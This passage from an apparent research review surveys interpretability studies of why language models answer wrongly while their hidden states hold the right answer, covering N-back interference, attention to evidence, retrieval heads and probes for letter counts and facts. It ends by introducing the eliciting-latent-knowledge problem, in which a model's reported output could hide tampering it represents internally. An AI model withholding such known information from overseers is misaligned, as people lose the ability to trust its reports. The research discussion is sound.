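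| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Average out the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Average out ten random heads from the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove the distractors' letter content completely | +0.46 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

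Halving the distractors' content helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N that Gong included. At N = 2 and 3, the models improved mainly by accepting fewer letters they should have rejected. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%.

Sharpening attention had little effect even when Gong applied it to every head at once. Among the settings tested, flatter attention gave the highest d′ in 19 of 30 cases and sharper attention in only two.

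This counts against a precision account in which the target receives only slightly more attention than its neighbours. But sharpening attention cannot change which token has the highest weight. On most lure errors, a neighbour already receives more attention than the target, so sharpening would tend to widen that neighbour's lead. The test therefore does not show whether attention heads that took more account of distance would make fewer errors.

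Gong explains the difference between the interventions with a simple model of the decision. The decision variable is the sum of a signal about the target, content from the distractors and random noise. If an intervention removes a fraction α of the distractors' content, sensitivity becomes

d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

S is how far the signal separates matches from non-matches. β is the change distractors make to this separation, and it is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". D is the variance distractors add to the decision, and Z is the variance from other noise. Removing distractor content reduces both the harmful shift β and the variance D. With the invented values S = 3, β = −1, D = 1 and Z = 1, d′ is 1.4 with no distractor content removed, 2.2 with half removed and 3.0 with all of it removed.

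Sharpening one head can remove only the distractor content that this head adds, and many other heads add distractor content too. If the head already puts 90% of its attention on the target, sharpening it removes little. A random subspace also removes little of the letters' content, less than 4% on average, because it covers only 19 of at least 512 directions.

The formula predicts that removing all the content works best, but halving it gave the larger median gain. Complete removal may disturb other computations that the formula leaves out.

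Qwen2.5-14B gained as follows:

| N | Unmodified d′ | d′ with distractor content halved | Change from a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.42 | 2.88 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 3.38 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 2.05 | +0.18 |

With the distractors weakened, the model did better at 3-back than it normally does at 2-back. A rise in d′ from 1.60 to 3.38 would increase accuracy from about 79% to 95% if matches and non-matches were equally common and the threshold favoured neither answer. The intervention also tended to help larger models more, so the problem does not disappear with size in this range.

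These results are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that a particular kind of internal content affects the answers. The distractors' letters cause many of the false alarms, and when their internal representation is weakened, the rest of the network can often reach the correct decision without retraining.

The experiment does not test everything the probe found, however, because Gong weakened the other letters but did not strengthen or erase the signal for how far back the match was. The intervention also gives the model information about the target, since it leaves only the target's letter fully intact. A model that merely checked whether the query's letter had appeared recently would then do well, because the target would be the clearest match. The gain shows that other letters cause errors, but not that the model had already singled out the target by its position.

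For the same reason, the method is not a remedy. The researcher has to know where the target is to leave it intact, so someone using a model to search a long document would have to find the passage first, and would then hardly need the intervention.

Gong also tried a version of Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers. The median gain was 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from halving the distractors' content. Xiong and colleagues saw the largest gains in the weakest models, while Gong's main intervention helped larger models more, so the two methods may not correct quite the same problem.

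### Why a second layer removes the decline

The precision account came from a transformer with a single attention layer. Its output is a weighted sum of the letters' vectors, so if the weights are fixed, the output cannot show whether two letters are equal. Larger models do not have this problem.

Suppose there are only two letters, A and B, and r(AB) is the decision score when the current letter is A and the target is B. Each letter adds its own contribution to the score, so

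r(AA) + r(BB) = r(AB) + r(BA)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If both matches scored higher than both non-matches, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. A single-layer model can therefore detect a match only if its attention weights change with the letters in its input.

The task becomes much easier with two layers. A head in the first layer can copy the letter that appeared N steps earlier into the query's hidden state, and the second layer can compare the two letters there without involving the rest of the sequence.

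Gong trained single-layer and two-layer models from scratch. In the single-layer models, d′ fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. In two-layer models with a residual stream and learned position codes, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 and did not decline as N increased. Xiong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to solve their working-memory tasks perfectly, and most of Gong and Zhang's larger variants exceeded 95% accuracy.

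Some two-layer models still failed. A head has to pick out one particular distance to copy the right letter, and models whose position codes did not allow this scored only 1.3 to 1.8.

Even in the single-layer models, the results do not fit the precision account well. Gong calculated how strongly each model's attention scores separated the target position from its neighbours. This margin did not shrink steadily as N grew, and it predicted neither d′ nor the rate of lure errors. Performance depended more on how much attention to the target differed between matches and non-matches.

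The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, so a lack of depth does not explain their errors. They may fail because their training never required this exact procedure. Training on ordinary text often rewards a model for finding an earlier occurrence of a word, but rarely for checking that the word appeared exactly three lines earlier. Gong's small models were trained only on the N-back test, so their success shows that the architecture can learn the task, but not that a language model learns it from text.

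### From short letter sequences to documents

Gong tested one synthetic task with 24 letters per sequence. The task requires an exact match at an exact distance, whereas a question about a document usually requires a match in meaning, and the passage can be anywhere. A lure also contains the matching letter and is wrong only because of its position, while a distracting document is wrong because of its content.

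The mathematical limit on attention allows sharp focus in a short prompt but could restrict it over many thousands of tokens. Gong's results therefore do not rule out imprecise attention in long documents. Testing for it requires measuring attention on the evidence sentences when a model answers wrongly.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to larger models or to models that can write before they answer. Hu and Lewis had models write out the letter from N steps back before judging the match, which turns one hidden decision into two visible steps. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only 14% and 17% of the time. Gong tested neither written retrieval nor a model as large as 70B, so the larger model's high scores may come from its size or from writing the letter out.

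Stronger models still have some difficulty reordering items. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated lists of digits almost perfectly in the original order but very badly in reverse. Interference between the digits is one possible cause. The comparison measured only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether a model had located the right digit before giving the wrong one.

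## Attention to the evidence when the answer is wrong

Gong's attention measurements come from sequences of 24 letters. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, took similar measurements on ordinary question-answering passages. They read the location of the evidence from the attention weights, without training a probe, and compared questions the models answered correctly with those they got wrong.

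On average, the deeper layers attend more to the evidence than to other text even when the answer is wrong, and two studies of models that read images report the same pattern. These averages don't show how many errors fit the pattern. A later study of selected attention heads found that they attended about half as much to the evidence on wrong answers as on correct ones, so some errors probably occur because the model fails to find the evidence.

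### From attention weights to sentence scores

The researchers give the model a passage followed by a question and have it produce one token. They record how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to each token of the passage. In each layer they average these weights over all heads, and then over the tokens of each sentence, so that a long sentence doesn't score high merely because of its length. Finally, they average over the last half of the layers:

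sentence score = mean over late layers of [mean over the sentence's tokens of (mean over heads of the attention weight)]

The method keeps every sentence that scores at least half as much as the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a model with four layers and two heads per layer is asked when a museum opened. The late layers are 3 and 4. In layer 3, one head puts 30% of its attention on the sentence "It opened in 1932." and the other puts 10% there. The two heads average 20%, which is an average of 4% per token over the sentence's five tokens. The table gives the rest of this invented example.

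| Sentence | Tokens | Layer 3: total (per token) | Layer 4: total (per token) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1932." | 5 | 20% (4%) | 40% (8%) | 6% |
| "The museum is in Lund." | 6 | 18% (3%) | 30% (5%) | 4% |
| "Its garden has old apple trees and a café." | 12 | 12% (1%) | 12% (1%) | 1% |

The highest score is 6%, so the threshold is 3%, and the method keeps the first two sentences. Because the threshold is relative, the method always keeps at least one sentence, even if the passage contains no evidence.

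### Evidence scores and their labels

Liu, Amjad and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Their main dataset was HotpotQA, in which questions often require combining facts from two articles and annotators have marked the supporting sentences. In their deeper layers, the models gave these sentences much more attention per token than they gave the rest of the passage, whether or not the answer was correct.

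The scores separated evidence sentences from the others with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions, and 0.69 to 0.73 on TriviaQA. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the AUC was 0.70 with scores from the first half of the layers and 0.92 with scores from the second half.

These AUCs pool correct and wrong answers. The separate results for wrong answers are average attention curves, which can hide large differences between questions. Suppose the evidence gets 11 times the passage's average attention on half of the errors and only the average on the other half. The mean across all errors is then six times the passage average, although the model failed to single out the evidence in half of them.

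The evidence labels are also rough outside HotpotQA. In the other three datasets, a sentence counts as evidence if it contains an accepted answer. This rule may inflate the score, because a model that is about to write "1932" will tend to attend to "1932" in the passage to copy it. On correct answers, the score therefore partly measures copying. The rule can also lower the score. Liu, Amjad and colleagues attribute the low AUC on TriviaQA to questions with several accepted answers, where many sentences count as evidence but the model needs only one.

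HotpotQA's human labels gave AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91, so the main result does not depend on the answer-string rule. However, word overlap could also explain the result, because evidence sentences often share words with the question, and attention heads that match repeated words would favour those sentences without identifying the answer. Ranking the sentences by how many words they share with the question would show how much the attention score adds beyond word overlap.

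A sentence can also contain both the right answer and the wrong one. In one HotpotQA example, the question is which team the footballer Lars Lunde played for when it lost the 1987 European Cup final. According to the passage, Bayern Munich lost that final to FC Porto, but the model answered "FC Porto". If the model attended to this sentence, it found the evidence but mistook the winner for the loser.

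### Marking the evidence in the prompt

The second step of SelfElicit puts a text marker before and after each selected sentence, adds an instruction to read the marked sentences carefully, and runs the model again. Unlike the restatements in the key-value experiments, this step doesn't repeat the answer or require anyone to know it in advance. For comparison, the researchers also marked the whole passage as important. The table shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions answered correctly.

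| Model | No marking | Whole passage marked | Selected sentences marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 60.7 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.8 | 71.3 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-12B | 59.2 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 71.3 | 73.3 |

The paper calls this measure exact match, but longer responses that contain the right answer evidently count as correct too. Some scores are higher than the corresponding word-overlap scores, which would be impossible if the response had to match the right answer exactly.

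Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 9.6 points is unusually large. The other five models gained between 1.5 and 4.4 points. Marking the whole passage added at most 1.8 points, so the markers and the instruction alone explain little of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, to 66.3%, when it first had to write out the relevant sentences, but this took about six times as long as SelfElicit.

The selection comes entirely from the model's own first run, so that run contained information about where the evidence was. Adding this information to the prompt improved the answers. This is evidence that the model left information unused in the first run, but it doesn't establish that the original errors were readout failures.

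One reason is that the second run has an advantage no single run could have. In the first run, the model processes the passage before it sees the question. In the second run, a marker in front of the evidence flags that sentence as important before the model reads it. This could raise accuracy even if the first run made full use of everything that reached its last token. Putting the query before the data had a similar effect on key-value retrieval in *Lost in the Middle*.

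The gain may also depend less on accurate selection than the main results suggest. In a separate comparison of layers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.9% when sentences were selected using the second half of its layers, and 61.9% using the first quarter, whose AUC was only 0.59. The percentages fit a sample of 700 questions, on which three points is 21 answers. The comparison has no score without marking, so it doesn't measure how much a poor selection helps. Marking the same number of randomly chosen sentences would be a cleaner control.

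Marking the individual tokens that received the most attention worked less well than marking sentences. On Natural Questions, marking tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.7% to 57.5%, whereas marking sentences raised it to 64.0%. Marking tokens may highlight only part of a number, such as "200" when the model splits "2002" into "200" and "2".

### Retrieval heads

SelfElicit averages over all heads, but only a few of them may do the copying. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads by hiding a sentence, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking about it.

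A head gets credit for copying a token if the model writes a token from the hidden sentence while the head gives its highest weight to that same token in the prompt. The head's retrieval score is

retrieval score = tokens copied from the hidden sentence / tokens in the hidden sentence

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues classify a head as a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of the heads in each model qualified.

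Retrieval heads affect the model's output. A long-context version of Llama-2-7B scored 63.6% on the test with its 20 strongest retrieval heads switched off, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads switched off. In Mistral-7B, switching off retrieval heads also made answers to questions about recent news articles worse, while switching off random heads had no significant effect.

When models failed, the retrieval heads often did not attend to the evidence. When a model extracted irrelevant text, the heads attended to the wrong part of the prompt. When it made up an answer, they attended mainly to the first few tokens, which contribute little to the output. The researchers induced some of these failures by switching off heads, and made-up answers became more common as they switched off more.

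A low retrieval score on a wrong answer is also partly a result of how the score is defined, because attending to the hidden sentence does not raise a head's score when the model writes something else. Wu and colleagues show the attention itself only for selected examples, so the share of ordinary errors in which these heads fail to attend to the evidence remains unknown.

The findings are compatible with those of Liu, Amjad and colleagues. If about 5% of heads, the retrieval heads, do most of the copying, attention averaged over all heads can be higher on the evidence than on other text while the retrieval heads attend to something else. Measuring the retrieval heads separately on HotpotQA errors would test this explanation.

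### Evidence regions in images

Vision-language models divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector and process these vectors together with the tokens of the question. Researchers can therefore measure attention to part of an image just as they measure attention to a sentence.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention to the evidence for questions about photographs, receipts and other documents in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. Again, the deeper layers paid more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the model was right or wrong. Across six models, the AUC for telling evidence patches from others ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 using the second half of the layers, and from 0.51 to 0.73 using the first half. The signal is weaker than in SelfElicit's text passages, although the units here are image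 patches, which are smaller than sentences.

The researchers then darkened the areas that received little attention and asked the question again. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points in eight models. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B selected the areas for them. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but because another model chose the areas, this gain doesn't show whether LLaVA-NeXT-7B had information it failed to use.

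The new prompt also told the models to use only words from the image. This alone may have helped, because the answers in these datasets are often words printed in the image. The researchers tested a prompt that asked models to focus on the relevant evidence but did not restrict the answer to words in the image. It changed average accuracy by less than one point.

### Text rendered as images

In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to document search. They rendered text passages as page images, which lets a model read the same text with about a third as many tokens. Their short passages came from the same four datasets as SelfElicit's.

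Zeng and colleagues found that all four models they tested attended more to the evidence in the later layers, even when the answer was wrong. Attention was slightly lower for wrong answers, most visibly in two related models, GLM-4.1V and Glyph. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models find the evidence but fail to use it, a failure they call "localization-without-utilization".

The evidence that some of these models find the relevant passage is weak. NDCG measures how well attention ranks evidence patches above others, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On NewsQA, the score rose from 0.26 in the first half of the layers to 0.47 in the second half for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 0.26 to 0.29 for GLM-4.1V.

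To test whether the models could make better use of the evidence, the researchers enlarged the human-labelled evidence to 1.5 times its original font size. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both versions of the page:

| | Correct with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with plain page | 260 | 55 |
| Wrong with plain page | 219 | 466 |

Enlarging the evidence raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. It corrected 219 of the 685 errors (32%) but made 55 of the 315 correct answers wrong.

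The larger type marks where the evidence is, but it also makes the words easier to read, so the corrected errors were not necessarily readout failures. A model may attend to the right patches and still be unable to read the letters. Consistent with this, a related method raised word overlap with the correct answer by 17.6 points on moderately blurred pages, compared with 6.8 points on clear ones.

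Legibility is unlikely to explain all the errors. The word-overlap score was 67.0 with only the two supporting paragraphs on the page and fell to 39.4 when the researchers added eight distracting paragraphs, so competing text seems to matter too.

The related method uses the model's attention instead of human labels to decide which words to enlarge. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA from 29.2% to 34.3%. Enlarging randomly chosen patches gave 30.4%, and enlarging the whole page to use a similar number of tokens gave 30.3%. These controls are better evidence that the gain depends on selecting the right text than SelfElicit's comparison of layers is. But the benefit varies greatly between models. In InternVL3.5-8B, the word-overlap score on HotpotQA rose only from 31.5 to 32.8, and enlarging the whole page gave 31.9.

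### Attention weight and use

A general objection to all these studies is that a head can attend to the right passage and copy nothing useful from it, so attention to a passage does not show that the model uses its content. In the N-back test, for example, heads often attended to the right letter on misses, but their outputs already indicated the wrong answer.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether concentrated attention predicts a correct answer. In three models, the correlation was close to zero. A probe trained on hidden states predicted correctness much better, with an AUC above 0.95 for two of the models on questions about whether an object was in the image. Yet hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, so the models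 did use some of what they attended to.

This experiment measures how concentrated attention is, but not whether it is on the evidence. A model that focuses sharply on the wrong object would count as having concentrated attention. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that attention to the evidence is unrelated to accuracy.

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, found that attention to the evidence was higher on correct answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset they tested, and the difference was clear in nine. They selected heads by how strongly each attends to evidence in an image, without considering whether the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, five such heads placed 22.1% of their attention to the image on the evidence when the answer was correct and 11.0% when it was wrong.

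This result is compatible with the earlier curves. The evidence covered less than 1% of the image patches on average, so 11.0% is still more than ten times the share it would get if attention were spread evenly. Models can therefore attend strongly to the evidence when they answer wrongly, yet much less than when they answer correctly.

In Qwen3.5-4B, four selected attention heads gave the evidence more than an even share of attention on 80% of the questions the model answered correctly and 55% of those it got wrong. On the other 45% of errors, these heads had not singled out the evidence by the end of the question. The model may have failed to find the evidence in these cases, but it reasons at length before it answers and could have found it later. The test also included only 29 errors.

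The difference may also reflect how hard the questions are. A tiny object attracts less attention and is harder to identify, so weak attention and wrong answers can occur together even if one doesn't cause the other. When Wang and colleagues compared a correct and a wrong attempt at the same question, attention to the evidence declined in the same way during both lines of reasoning.

The selected heads do affect the answers. Switching off four of them lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while switching off four random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 73.5%. Training these heads to attend more to the evidence had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy by 1.8 points over the same training without this goal.

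Removing the rest of the image did not help this model much either. On 524 questions, it answered 60.1% correctly with all the image patches and 60.7% with only the patches that contained the evidence. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on questions that relate several objects but fell by 6.3 points on questions about a single small detail, where the model apparently needed some of the surroundings. Highlighting the evidence can thus correct errors caused by competing material, but the model still answered about four in ten of these questions wrongly with almost all of that material removed.

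## Correct answers present inside the model but not given: letter counts and recalled facts

Language models also give wrong answers when they have no long prompt to search, such as when they count the letters in a single word or recall a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. Researchers have decoded correct answers to both kinds of question from the hidden states of models that answered wrongly. In one study of counting, probes recovered the correct count for most errors. For facts, a test with strict controls found a decodable correct answer in only a minority of errors.

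### Letters in a word

A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it can count letters only if it has learned how each token is spelled. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts.

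The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on new words. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were more than 90% accurate at predicting how often a letter occurs in a single token. Accuracy for the whole word was still above 80% at the word's last token, where the model has to combine several tokens, but it was below 80% in every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the information therefore seems to get lost on the way to that position.

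These accuracies cover both the prompts the model answered correctly and those it got wrong, but the averages again set a lower limit on how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. If a probe is right on 80% of prompts and the model is wrong on 67%, the probe must be right on at least 1 − 0.20/0.67, or 70%, of the model's errors. The two figures come from different sets of words, so this is only a rough guide.

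A linear probe could also do some of the counting itself, because it computes weighted sums. If the hidden state recorded only which tokens make up the word, the probe could learn how many i's each common token contains and add them up. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control task because no test word appeared in the training data, but test words can still share tokens with training words. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so length alone is a clue. Asking about a different letter would help settle this. If the probe for "i" did equally well when the prompt asked about "t", the hidden state would contain the word's spelling but not necessarily the answer to the question.

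### What the last layers do to the count

To find out where the correct count loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and tracked this quantity from layer to layer:

gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the correct answer

In the last layer, the probability of the model's habitual answer rose by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, the researchers attribute nearly all the change to the final MLP, which they estimate suppresses about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability mass. In Qwen, they attribute about 4% to the second-to-last MLP, 9% to the attention heads in the last layer and 8% to the final MLP.

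"Suppression" overstates what this measure shows, because the gap also widens when only the wrong answer's percentage rises. For example, if the correct count stays at 30% while the model's wrong answer rises from 35% to 42.5%, the gap grows by 7.5 points.

The choice of prompts also matters. When the model answers wrongly, its answer must end up scoring higher than the correct count, so some layer must have put it ahead. The Llama model answers almost at random, and a last layer that merely turned near-ties into clear winners would widen the wrong answer's lead on every error, but would favour the correct count on correct trials. In Qwen, a last layer that always promotes "1" would favour the correct answer whenever the true count is 1. Repeating the measurement on correct answers would show whether these layers work against the correct count or just promote a habitual answer.

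Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying in the output of one last-layer attention head from a run with the desired answer moved the result 10% to 15% further from that answer. However, the researchers used only prompt pairs where the model preferred the correct count in the first run, so this head reduced the preference for the correct answer without reversing it. Karim and colleagues' claim that late MLPs corrupt the correct value also rested on patching results that fit other explanations.

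The larger models and the instruction-tuned versions showed similar patterns. Much larger commercial models have since improved. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading chatbots in November 2025 correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but could still make errors on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports probe accuracy on only the prompts where a model miscounted the items in a list. The seven models gave the correct count on about 30% to 89% of prompts. When they were wrong, a last-layer probe at the answer position still predicted the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, probe accuracy was about 7%, and always giving the most common count would have scored 11% to 26%. A probe trained to predict the model's own answer reached only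 40% to 76% on the same errors, so the first probe was not simply decoding the model's wrong answer.

But a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probe may partly be detecting the prompt's length. The same concern applies to *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), in which models count copies of one token. Probes can decode the count from every layer after the input vectors, while the wrong answer becomes fixed only 85% to 93% of the way through the network. A model can encode length without having converted it into the number it is supposed to write.

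### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

For facts learned in training, researchers first have to decide what it means for a model to know something. A single wrong reply may be bad luck, and many answers have several correct wordings. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair every correct one with every wrong one, and compute

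K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K can be computed from external or internal scores. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, the model processes the question together with a candidate answer, and a linear probe estimates from the hidden state whether the candidate is correct. A model has "hidden knowledge" if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

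One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's scores were as follows:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
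| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its K is 1.

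Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model judge which answers were correct. The probe's K was higher than the best external K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 40% in relative terms (0.70 compared with 0.50, for example). The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

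The size of the gap depends on the external scores. Asking the model to judge each candidate gave a higher K than the other two external scores in every setting, and a better way of asking might narrow the gap further. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found little hidden knowledge when models judged whether statements were valid. The difference between a model's logits for "YES" and "NO" already ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models mostly failed because the threshold between "YES" and "NO" was in the wrong place. As in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-label example, the output scores contained the information even though the highest-scoring answer was wrong. This task did not involve recalling obscure facts, so the result does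 not refute the gap in *Inside-Out*, but it shows why the comparison needs strong external scores.

### Answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

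"Never" here means rarely, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. Some of the top rankings may also be luck. The 9% is about one in six of the questions without a correct sample. A random ranking would put the reference answer first one time in 10 if there were nine wrong candidates, and one time in 50 if there were 49.

The probe's training data counts against the idea that it succeeded merely by favouring probable answers. The correct answers in that data were the model's own preferred answers, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling, so a probe that relied on probability would have ranked these improbable reference answers low.

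A more serious limitation is that the model processes the candidate answer before the probe scores it. The words "Volvo Buses" may activate associations that the question alone does not. The result shows that the model can recognise the answer when it is supplied, but not that the answer was in its hidden states when it began to reply. The location probes avoid this problem because they read the hidden state before the model had received or written any answer.

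Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised the models' average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer, but adding that answer requires already knowing it.

### Decoding an answer and selecting it

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examine the hidden states just before the first token of the answer, before the model has read any of the correct answer. They distinguish whether an answer is readable from whether the model selects it. An answer is readable if its first token scores higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other people's birthplaces. The model selects the answer if that token has the highest final logit among all tokens that contain a letter or digit.

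They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions from PopQA. The table gives the share of selection failures in which the answer was readable, as a range across the models.

| Method of reading | Readable failures |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Lens with a fitted correction for each layer | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Same type of probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
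| All three methods agree (random-label probe excluded) | 9.8–16.0% |

The randomized control scored close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. The trained probe scored 14 to 21 percentage points higher than the control in every model, so the correct answer is readable inside the model in some failures. But each method found the answer in less than half of the failures, and the methods often disagreed about which failures contained it. In the remaining failures, the model may not have retrieved the fact, or may have held it in a form that these methods miss.

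Ruscio and Thompson then tested how much support the correct token needs. Let h be the final hidden state after rescaling, and let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the correct token's entry in the output matrix. The edit is

h′ = h + (T − h · u)u

where T is the median value of h · u when the model answers correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h · u is 2, T is 5 and the token's output vector has length 2. The edit raises the correct token's logit from 4 to 10. If the rival token's output vector overlaps with u, its logit might rise as well, say from 9 to 9.9, and the correct token would win narrowly.

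This edit made the correct first token rank first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random changes of the same size. Lowering the rival to its usual level did so in only 2.6% to 7.6%. When the models continued writing after the edit, the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of failures. The correct first token is often not enough, since many names begin with "San", for example.

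The high recovery rate is weak evidence of what the model had encoded. The edit uses the correct answer and raises its score directly, so it can work even if the model never retrieved the fact. In fact, readable failures recovered less often than unreadable ones with similar initial gaps between the correct token and its rival. The difference ranged from 6.8 to 16.3 points across the eight models and was statistically clear in five.

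Ruscio and Thompson also considered a general preference for common words as one possible source of the missing support. The models' average final state tended to favour frequent tokens, and it favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures.

Changing the prompt format had a clearer effect. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format led to the correct answer and another to a wrong one. Copying the hidden state that enters the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one made the model predict the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12.0%. Copying only the outputs of the late MLPs worked in 50.0% to 90.0%, so late MLPs can support a correct answer as well as work against one. The models could therefore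 retrieve these facts, but the copied state may have carried the answer, so the experiment does not show that the answer was present in the failing run.

In a further test on readable failures, Ruscio and Thompson removed the correct token's direction at the layer where it was most readable. The correct token's final logit fell by 1.4 to 3.5 relative to its rival's, while removing a random direction changed the difference by less than 0.1. This partly answers the objection that a model may not use what a probe can read, because the signal affected the output scores, although it was too weak to make the correct token win. Some of the drop is expected, since the residual stream carries this direction straight to the output matrix. Ruscio and Thompson also warn that repeated questions may have mixed up some records in this test.

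Such measurements are sensitive to coding errors. The code for an earlier version of the paper mistakenly rescaled the final hidden state twice, and the resulting logits matched the model's own top choice in only 16% to 88% of checks, depending on the model. In that version, the edit seemed to have almost no effect in Qwen2.5-3B, but in the revised experiments it worked on 90.7% of that model's failures. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. They withdrew the claim that models fall into two distinct types.

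### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers are interested in the gap between a model's internal information and its output because they may one day need to ask an AI system about things they cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted pictures look best to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. To predict that picture correctly, the model must represent the tampering internally. The problem is how to train the model to report such information when asked.

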